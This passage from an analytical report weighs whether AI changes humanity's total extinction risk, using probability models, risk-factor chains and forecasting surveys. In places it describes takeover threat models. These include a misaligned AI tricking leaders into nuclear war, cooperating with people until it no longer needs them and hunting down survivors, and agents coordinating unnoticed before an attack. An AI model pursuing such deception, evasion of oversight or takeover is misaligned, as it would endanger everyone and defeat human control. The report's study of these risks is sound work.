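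Richards and colleagues anticipate the first point. They argue that a fully automated economy would require great advances in robotics, and that each major step would be a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. They make the same point about giving AI control of weapons. Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. OpenAI missed one in May 2026, when a team saw some of the agents' messages but the company did not understand what they meant. Companies and governments will also have strong reasons to automate mines, factories and armies, because their rivals are doing it. A misaligned system could cooperate with them until it no longer needed people.

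Finally, they compare worrying about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They are right that a terrible outcome does not justify giving absolute priority to a minuscule risk. But the comparison holds only if the risk is minuscule, which depends on their other arguments. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% can take it seriously without assuming that extinction would be infinitely bad.

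### What exactly is new

Three things about a takeover could be new: who starts it, how people die, and the ability to adapt to survivors. An AI system that tricked leaders into a nuclear war would be a new actor using existing weapons. The change of actor matters because some existing defences depend on who the attacker is. Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders who fear retaliation against their own country, and an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. Other defences, such as a physical lock on a missile, work no matter who attempts the launch.

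Whether takeover by misaligned AI is a new route to extinction depends on whether "new" means that the route is impossible without AI, that its probability is negligible without AI, or that AI starts it.

| Route to extinction | Impossible without AI? | Negligible without AI? | Started by AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI warning system's false alarm starts a nuclear war | No | Depends on the threshold | Yes, by mistake |
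| A misaligned system tricks leaders into a nuclear war | No | Depends on the threshold | Yes |
| A terrorist uses AI to design a disease that no human team could make | Yes | Yes | No |
| A misaligned system takes control and hunts down the survivors | Not strictly | Yes | Yes |

Whether a route would be impossible without AI is a poor test of whether it is new, because the answer depends heavily on wording. "A misaligned AI system tricks leaders into a nuclear war" is impossible without AI simply because it mentions AI, but a human spy could do what "someone tricks leaders into a nuclear war" describes. When the description doesn't specify who acts, hardly any route is strictly impossible without AI. Human fanatics could even hunt down the last survivors and then kill themselves.

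It is more useful to ask whether a route's probability would be negligible without AI, but that requires a threshold. If negligible means below 0.01% a century, nuclear war is already a route without AI, given the 0.1% risk we invented for it earlier. With a threshold of 1% it is not, and an AI system that raised the risk above 1% would have opened a new route, even though the weapons are seventy years old. The pursuit of survivors would count as new at any sensible threshold, because it is hard to imagine people who had both the ability to kill everyone and the wish to die with them.

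Judging whether a route is new by who starts it gives odd results. This test leaves out the terrorist's disease, which nobody could have made before, and includes the false alarm, one of the oldest fears about nuclear weapons. Richards and colleagues mention the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which has no intelligence but can start the end of the world by following a simple rule stored on tape.

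So far, this report has counted a route as new if it would be impossible or negligible without AI, regardless of who starts it. By that definition, takeover is new mainly because of its last step, for which there is the least evidence. The early steps resemble what human hackers, spies and coup plotters already do.

Sienicki and Sienicki instead sort the risks by where the harmful decisions come from. A risk is AI-driven if a system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, as in a takeover. It is AI-enabled if a person supplies the harmful aim and AI helps them carry it out, as with the terrorist's disease. It is sociotechnical if the harm comes from the way people, institutions and machines interact, as when hurried officers believe a false alarm.

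The categories overlap. The agents' decisions drove the July attack, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and overlooked early signs. The classification is more useful for deciding where to intervene than whether a route is new. Better alignment helps against AI-driven harm, but it may do nothing against a terrorist whose AI system follows instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that cyberattacks, military errors and infrastructure failures happen without advanced AI, so anyone who blames AI for such a risk has to show how AI changes it.

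### Routes nobody has described

All these tests assume that we can describe the route. *On extinction risk over time and AI* uses a comparison with chess to suggest that we may not be able to. A beginner playing a strong engine can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. Similarly, we might expect a superintelligent system to defeat humanity even if we could not say how.

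A chess beginner can reasonably expect to lose to an engine without knowing how, because engines have beaten people in many games. The comparison shows that failing to describe a method of takeover is weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't tell us how likely it is that one exists, because there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

This is a problem for any estimate of the total risk. Assigning probabilities normally means listing the possibilities and dividing 100% among them, and here the list is incomplete. One solution is to add a *catch-all*, a single entry covering all unlisted routes. If the listed routes total 9.1%, as in the earlier example of harmful AI, and the catch-all has an independent probability of 1%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.909 × 0.99, or about 10%.

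Philosophers call the discovery of a possibility we had not considered, such as a new route to extinction, *growing awareness*. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If we thought a pandemic was thirty times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, we should still think so after adding the new route. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not always require this, because a new possibility can affect how we compare the old ones. For example, someone who has just realised that AI could disable hospitals everywhere has a reason to worry more about pandemics, but much less reason to worry more about nuclear war.

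It is also unclear how a newly identified route should change the catch-all. Suppose someone has listed only nuclear war and pandemics, and then learns about the long-lasting greenhouse gases that RAND studied. They could move some probability from the catch-all to the gases and leave the total unchanged. But if they missed such a simple method, they may have missed others, and perhaps the catch-all should have been larger.

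A catch-all is still useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on an incomplete list. In the earlier example, protective AI reduced the total risk from 3.2% to 2.2%. If AI also added about a 1% chance of extinction by some unlisted route, that benefit would disappear. Someone who finds that plausible should not be confident that AI makes us safer, even if every listed figure is right. But there may also be unlisted routes without AI, and AI may find defences that nobody has thought of. Only the difference AI makes to these unknowns counts towards its net effect.

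The main weakness of a catch-all is that evidence can hardly change it in any principled way. To learn from the July attack, for instance, we would need to know how likely such an attack would be if there were some unknown way to kill everyone, and nobody can say. Two people who start at 10% and 0.01% may therefore never agree. A catch-all also can't help us choose which vaccine to stockpile or which factory to guard.

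In a takeover, an AI system that killed people by an unknown method would still have to be highly capable, pursue an unintended aim, gain the means to act and get past the people trying to stop it. Measures that block those steps work even if nobody ever learns the method.

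## Slow weakening of society: AI as a contributor to many routes

AI could make extinction more likely without any AI system attacking anyone. If AI leaves a society worse informed, more divided or more hostile to its neighbours, that society may cope less well with a pandemic or an international crisis. AI would then be a risk factor for extinction rather than a route to it.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI can raise existential risk even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. One of the first full accounts of how this could happen, it was published shortly before the release of ChatGPT, when most people encountered AI mainly as the software that chose their search results and social media posts. Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that narrow AI might be enough to pose an existential risk,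 but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the connections between AI and existential risk.

The diagram traces paths from AI to dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, through AI's effects on social media, cybersecurity and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. Because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out most of AI's benefits, the diagram can show how AI might raise the total risk, but not whether it does.

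### From social media to a pandemic

In one chain, recommendation systems leave the public worse informed, the public then resists the measures that would contain a pandemic, and the pandemic kills more people, or in the worst case everyone.

The effect of recommendation systems on public information had the most evidence in 2022. Social media companies sell advertising, so they train these systems to hold people's attention, and posts that make people angry hold it well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also cite the American investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. A Russian organisation had used features of Facebook's algorithm to gather like-minded users into large groups, then gradually made them more receptive to false stories.

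The effect on people's behaviour in a pandemic is less clear. False claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during COVID-19, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how many people refused a vaccine because an algorithm showed them such a claim. People have opposed vaccines for as long as vaccines have existed, so we would need that number to know what AI added.

The step from a badly handled pandemic to extinction has the least evidence. A disease deadly enough to threaten the species would be harder to dismiss than COVID-19, since people would see their neighbours dying. The last survivors would probably live in isolated places, where online information would make little difference. But public cooperation could affect whether defences stop the disease before it gets that far. The earlier fault tree used an invented 40% probability that defences would fail. If worse information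 raised this to 44%, the probability of extinction by pandemic would rise from 3% to 3.3%.

The diagram also includes a shorter path to a pandemic, in which AI helps someone design the pathogen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called this path speculative in 2022, citing mainly AI's success at predicting protein shapes. The 2025 laboratory trial tested part of it and found no clear benefit to novices. Unlike the evidence about vaccine refusal, that trial had a comparison group.

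### From rivalry to war or careless development

Another chain starts with competition between states. Governments expect AI to bring military and economic power, so they race to develop it. The race makes them more suspicious of each other, which could lead to nuclear war. It also makes them more willing to skip safety work, which could lead to the release of a misaligned system.

There was good evidence of rivalry in 2022. China had published a national AI plan in 2017, and an American commission had warned that the country's technological predominance was under threat. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that such warnings can feed a race whether or not they are accurate. They offer the later links mainly as possibilities.

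The rivalry has become more explicit since then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the American government sees AI as critical to its military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. The evidence on whether competition makes developers careless is mixed. OpenAI's exception for matching a less careful rival is the kind of effect Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen feared, but the company did not rely on it when it released Astra. Rival governments have also cooperated, as Biden and Xi did in their joint statement on nuclear decisions.

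Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively suggest that rivalry between states deserves particular attention, because it affects five of the six dangers in their diagram, while surveillance affects only one. They admit this is speculative. The number of dangers a factor affects is a poor guide to its importance, because the dangers differ so much in size. With the invented baseline used earlier, doubling the risk from nuclear war adds 0.1 percentage points to the total, while raising the pandemic risk by a tenth adds 0.3.

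AI is a risk factor in most of the diagram, but not all of it. AI that helps someone design a pathogen directly changes an existing route to extinction. In the diagram, surveillance leads to a permanent repressive regime, which would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense but would leave people alive.

### How small harms could cross a threshold

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

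Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

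The mechanism is a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's own, shows why a cascade can have a threshold. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. As long as R is below 1, the expected number of failures that follow from a single shock, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each failure directly causes 0.5 more on average (R = 0.5), one initial failure leads to an average total of two, including itself. Suppose five harms each raise R by 0.1. After the first harm, the average total rises to 2.5, an increase hardly anyone would notice. After the fourth, it reaches 10. The fifth brings R to 1, and in this model only the size of the society then limits the average cascade. People would probably blame the fifth harm or the final shock, although all five harms raised R by the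 same amount.

A regulator who examined each harm separately could therefore approve all five. Kasirzadeh recommends that bodies overseeing different sectors share data and watch for combined effects, and that a central authority oversee the most advanced systems.

But R need not keep rising. After a large blackout, engineers might install more backup power, and voters might demand stricter rules. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the decline. This is slightly unfair, because her illustration allows for temporary recoveries, though its overall trend is towards fragility. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, and says that researchers still need to test such models against history and experiments. Until they do, it will be hard to distinguish a society nearing collapse from one in temporary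 decline.

The scenario also ends in irreversible collapse, which is not extinction. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse today would be global, but it is a weaker reason to think the collapse would be permanent, and it is little evidence about whether anyone would survive. People who don't depend on the electricity grid or world trade would lose the least if both failed.

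So in this report's terms, accumulated harms are mainly a risk factor. They would lead to extinction only if something else killed the survivors of the collapse. The scenario includes wars and small laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens, which could do this, but those are existing routes that AI has made more likely.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse and without any AI system planning it. According to the paper, governments and economies serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. Less obviously, institutions also depend on people because companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to give people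 what they want.

Governments funded by oil offer a partial comparison. They depend less on taxes, so they have less reason to listen to the public. But they still need people to run ministries and police the streets. A state that used AI for those jobs too might hardly need its citizens at all.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps its human workers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that slows automation may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. By the time most people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

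Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose most of their influence but may still live comfortably, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a short path to the absolute case, in which AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford basic necessities.

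This would cause extinction only if it happened to everyone. People without wages could still grow food, unless AI-run companies outbid them for the land or ruined the climate. Some people would own shares in those companies, and governments could tax the profits to support the rest. One could reply that property rights and taxes depend on enforcement by institutions that would no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result, but their argument supports the claim that people would lose influence much more strongly than the claim that everyone would die.

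If gradual disempowerment ended in extinction, it would be a new route, because no economy could run without people before AI. At an earlier stage, it could also be a risk factor for other routes. For instance, a government that depends little on its citizens has less reason to protect them from a pandemic.

Jedlička objects mainly that people would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and strikes by writers. The workers at risk this time are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly, because Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

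The precedents are only partly encouraging, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change, so resistance would have to succeed early. Resistance could also create new dangers. Jedlička thinks disputes over AI might grow into major social conflict, and a civil war in a nuclear-armed country would make the world less safe.

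The point about uneven spread is stronger, at least as an argument against extinction. A single country that kept people at the centre of its economy could preserve the species, as long as its more automated neighbours left it alone.

### Can a long chain connect anything to extinction?

One can link almost anything to human extinction with enough steps. A bad harvest raises the price of bread, hungry people overthrow their government, the new government invades a neighbour, and the war goes nuclear. Each step has happened or could happen, but few people would call a bad harvest an extinction risk.

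Simple arithmetic shows why most such chains matter so little. Suppose that AI affects extinction only through some intermediate condition B, such as a badly hampered response to disasters. Then AI's effect on the probability of extinction is:

effect = (change in P(B)) × (P(E | B) − P(E | not B))

If AI raises the probability of a hampered response from 30% to 40%, and a hampered response raises the probability of extinction from 3% to 4%, then AI raises the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points (10% of 1 point). If AI instead raised the probability of an earlier condition by 10 points, and that condition raised the probability of a hampered response by 10 points, the effect would fall to 0.01 points. Each extra link multiplies the effect by another number, usually well below 1.

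Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, for example, links AI to climate change through carbon emissions. They cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. That does contribute to climate change, but it is less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year. The AI industry's total emissions matter more, and any argument about AI's effect on the climate should use that total.

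Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that accumulated harms are too complex to track or predict. She thinks the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations, because a simple story about one superintelligent system ignores how AI interacts with the rest of society. This is a fair defence of studying the subject, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. A theory in which almost any bad news counts as a step towards collapse would also be very hard to refute.

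A better reply is that the size of the effect at the end matters more than the length of the chain. Smoking causes cancer through a long series of changes in the body, and doctors established the danger by comparing smokers with non-smokers, before they understood every change. Researchers can't compare worlds where humans died out with worlds where they didn't, but they can measure effects partway along the chain. They can test whether changing a recommendation system alters how many people get vaccinated, or whether AI advice makes officials in a simulated crisis more willing to escalate.

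Many small effects can also add up. It is probably safe to ignore a condition that affects only one remote danger, but not one that makes governments worse at handling every emergency. If AI also helps people find reliable medical advice, an assessment should count that too, because someone who counts only the harms will always conclude that AI makes things worse.

### Three existing routes, each a fifth more likely

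Suppose AI's only effect is to make societies a little worse at preventing and handling disasters, so that each existing route to extinction becomes a fifth more likely. AI never takes control, never pursues an aim of its own and opens no new route. The table uses the same invented baseline as before, over one century.

| Route | Without AI | With AI | What people would call the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
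| Pandemic | 3% | 3.6% | A pathogen |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.12% | Nuclear weapons |
| All else | 0.1% | 0.12% | Something else |
| Takeover | none | none | AI |
| Total | about 3.19% | about 3.83% | |

With AI, the chance of survival is 0.964 × 0.9988 × 0.9988, or about 0.9617, compared with 0.9681 without it. AI therefore raises the chance of extinction by about 0.64 percentage points. The cause-labelled probability of extinction by AI is zero, because every extinction in this world would be attributed to a pandemic, a war or some other disaster.

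In this world, an expert who put the chance of "extinction by AI" at zero would be right, and so would one who said that AI had made extinction a fifth more likely. The increase is about as large as if AI had not changed the odds of the existing routes but had added a takeover route with a probability of 0.66%. About one in six extinctions would not have happened without AI, but even a perfect account of the pandemic or war that caused an extinction might not show whether it would have happened anyway. Doctors face the same problem when a patient who smoked has lung cancer, since some non-smokers get it too.

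If AI instead made each route a fifth less likely, the total would fall to about 2.56%, and the probability of extinction by AI would still be zero. That probability therefore doesn't measure whether AI makes humanity safer. The change in the total also depends heavily on the largest existing risk. If AI made nuclear war and "all else" a fifth more likely but cut the pandemic risk from 3% to 2.96%, the total would stay the same.

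## Extinction forecasts: what the survey questions ask

Quoted figures for the risk of extinction from AI usually come from surveys or forecasting contests that asked about extinction caused by AI. These figures don't show whether AI makes extinction more or less likely overall. A few researchers have also asked about the probability of extinction from any cause. Very few have asked how that probability would change if AI advanced faster, which comes closest to measuring AI's net effect.

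### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on extinction and other catastrophes from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on these dangers or *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurately forecasting events up to about two years ahead. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, explains that they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for distant dates the Institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

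In one question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100. The median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For a separate question about extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Both groups therefore attributed a large part of the total risk to AI, but these medians don't show what the total would be without AI.

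Forecasters disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the forecasts into yearly risks, leaving out answers of exactly zero. Converted back, the middle 90% of the forecasts for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

It is hard to say whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group and may simply know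 each other's opinions well.

People also find it hard to put a number on very unlikely events. *A major flaw* (2025) reports that when the Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, after showing them examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million. Answers given as percentages were about a million times higher. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. An employee of the Institute thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, since they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could explain the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

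### Surveys of AI researchers

In an older type of survey, researchers assume that human-level AI will exist and then judge its consequences. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports on a questionnaire that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. Respondents divided 100% among five possibilities for the "overall impact on humanity, in the long run", from extremely good to an existential catastrophe. They gave existential catastrophe 18% on average. The average was 24% among attendees of two conferences on general AI and 8% among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

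The questionnaire had no matching question about a future without human-level AI, even though "overall impact" sounds like a net effect. A respondent might think AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity and a 3% chance of saving it from a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. They would put 2% under catastrophe and count the rescue among the good outcomes, so their answer would look like a warning even though they believe AI makes extinction less likely.

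The research group AI Impacts has since run larger surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* that the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

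Grace and her colleagues also asked about extinction directly, giving different wordings to different respondents. One wording asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, both without a time limit and with a limit of a hundred years. When the wording specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%.

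These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Each wording went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups should have been similar. The more specific description probably made the danger easier to imagine.

The dates in the same survey were even less consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that the researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116.

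The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, which may be far more likely. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff uses historical comparisons, such as the effect of humans on other species, to make starting estimates of the risks from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The estimates range from 0.01% to about 17% for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AGI taking control of humanity's resources. A researcher who answered 5% might therefore have been thinking almost entirely of futures in which people survive.

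Hadshar quotes a forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, of a 1.9% chance that an AI failure will reduce the human population by more than 95% by 2100. This outcome also might not be extinction, since it could leave almost 400 million people alive. The forecast also depends on whether people would blame AI for, say, a disease that a terrorist had used AI to design.

Survey questions still often name AI as the cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an "AI-caused catastrophe" at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. To decide whether to slow AI development, they would also need to know how slowing it would affect other risks.

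### Forecasts for two different worlds

Estimating AI's net effect on extinction risk requires two forecasts of extinction from any cause, one assuming that advanced AI arrives by some date and one assuming that it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute obtained the first in a survey after the 2022 tournament. It told participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and asked for the "probability of human extinction" by 2100, without naming a cause. The median answer was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 experts.

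Hadshar compares these answers with the same groups' forecasts of extinction *by AI*, which were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, and concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI. But the question that assumed AGI named no cause of extinction, so its answers should be compared with the tournament's forecasts of extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. On that comparison, assuming AGI changed neither group's estimate.

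Taken literally, this has a surprising consequence. Anyone's overall forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts for the two possible worlds:

P(E) = P(AGI) × P(E | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(E | no AGI)

If P(E) and P(E | AGI) are both 1%, then P(E | no AGI) must also be 1%. The superforecasters would then have thought humanity was equally in danger with or without AGI, and so would the experts, whose figures were both 6%. I doubt that many of them believed this, and medians need not satisfy the formula even when each person's forecasts do.

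Many participants probably took the follow-up question to be about extinction caused by AGI. It also defined extinction less precisely, and only some participants answered it. A matching question about a world without AGI would have shown what participants meant.

The newest attempt comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026, the panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

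| Median expert, by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk | about 30% | 67% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | roughly 7% (estimated) | 15% |

The 7% is a rough estimate, 2% divided by 30%. If it is about right, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the total risk, the same as it adds to the risk of AI-related catastrophes. That would mean the experts expect AI to add its own dangers and leave other risks about the same.

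That conclusion depends on what the forecasters counted as AI-related. Some argued that AI would become so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. The total does not depend on this classification.

The pair still doesn't measure how much AI changes the risk of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. Both scenarios also include AI, and slow progress until 2030 doesn't rule out superintelligence in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute itself claims only to "partially identify" the added risk. It asked about benefits in its next survey, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These figures don't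 measure how much extinction risk AI would remove.

### Why the difference may not be AI's doing

Even two perfect conditional forecasts might not measure the effect of AI, as the earlier arms-race example showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. Advanced AI arrives by 2040 in 80% of tense worlds, where governments race to build it, and in 20% of calm ones. The risk of extinction is 4% in a tense world and 1% in a calm one, whether or not AI arrives.

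80% of the worlds with AI are tense, so their average risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1%, or 3.4%. Only 20% of the worlds without AI are tense, so their average risk is 1.6%. A forecaster who understood all this would correctly report a difference of 1.8 percentage points, even though AI has no effect on extinction in this example.

The error can also make AI look less dangerous than it is. A nuclear war might destroy the factories that make AI chips, in which case many scenarios without advanced AI would be unusually dangerous. If humanity died out in 2035 before building advanced AI, AI would not arrive by 2040, so that extinction would be counted among the scenarios without AI.

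The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* shows how much a conditional forecast can depend on news. The study brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1% if independent testers concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discusses the results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

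The worried group's forecast depended heavily on whether great powers went to war by 2030. Karger suggests the group expected a war to speed up investment in AI. If so, AI arriving early would be partly a sign of war, which is dangerous for other reasons too.

### How a list of causes changes the answer

People tend to give an event a higher probability when a question splits it into its possible causes. Psychologists found an early version of this *unpacking effect* with a fault tree.

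Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which people attributed 7.8% of failures. Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had given 39% in total. That 39% should have moved to "all other problems", raising it to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches. People judged the same causes more important when they were shown as two branches instead of one.

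Tversky and Koehler (1994) found the same thing with causes of death. People estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

If extinction forecasts work the same way, a survey that describes several ways for AI to kill everyone will produce a higher estimate than one that asks only about AI in general. A survey that lists only AI and nuclear war may also lead people to overlook other causes. To test this properly, researchers would ask one random group for the total risk of extinction and another for the risk from each cause, then compare the total with the sum. The 2022 tournament collected both kinds of forecast, though it wasn't designed for this test.

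| Superforecasters' median, by 2100 | Extinction |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | about 0.47% |
| Stated total from any cause | 1% |

The stated total is about twice the sum, which is the opposite of what the unpacking effect predicts. Part of the gap may come from causes that aren't on the list. But the medians for separate causes also need not sum to the median total. Suppose three forecasters consider three causes, and each gives 3% to a different cause and zero to the other two. The median for every cause is zero, so the medians sum to zero, yet all three forecasters put the total at 3%.

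The experts' figures are even harder to add because they come from different groups. AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear war at 0.55%, but the total of 6% came from experts of every kind. A better check would add up each person's forecasts for the separate causes and compare the sum with that person's own total.

Two other results fit the unpacking effect better. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents rated a particular way of losing to AI as more likely than AI-caused extinction in general. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 categories of AI risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts judged a catastrophe within five years to be more than 10% likely in 18 of the categories. If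 those categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

The Institute's panel gave a much lower figure when asked one broad question. Its median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A quarter of that chance fell by the end of 2031, which gives about a 16% chance by then. Overlap between the 18 categories could explain much of the difference, as could the intangible harms, which the panel's question left out. Still, people who judge dangers one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together.

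### A better pair of questions

A better pair of questions would name no cause, use the strict meaning of extinction and describe worlds that differ only in whether AI arrives. The difference between a participant's two answers would then be their estimate of AI's net effect on the odds of extinction. Half of the participants should see the questions in reverse order, in case the first answer influences the second. Researchers could also measure the unpacking effect by showing a list of possible causes to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

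Survey questions have to be worded simply enough that people answer the question they were asked. In the LEAP survey, the panel predicted what share of its members would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the Institute once presented the result as the probability of rapid AI progress. The Institute corrected its text, but the author suspects that many respondents had misunderstood the question too.

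The pair also needs a clear definition of AI. The one below follows the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert in that survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. An arrival date of 2040 is somewhat earlier, but it leaves six decades before 2100 in which AI could cause other disasters or prevent them. To compare AI now with AI later, researchers could replace the obstacle in the second question with a delay of twenty years.

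> Two hypothetical worlds are identical until 1 January 2040, including their governments, conflicts, weapons and AI systems, and neither has AGI before then. AGI means an AI system that anyone can buy and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the first world, the first AGI goes on sale on 1 January 2040. In the second, an unexpected technical obstacle stops anyone from building AGI before 2101 but has no other effect. For each world, what is the probability that no human being is alive on 31 December 2100, whatever the cause?

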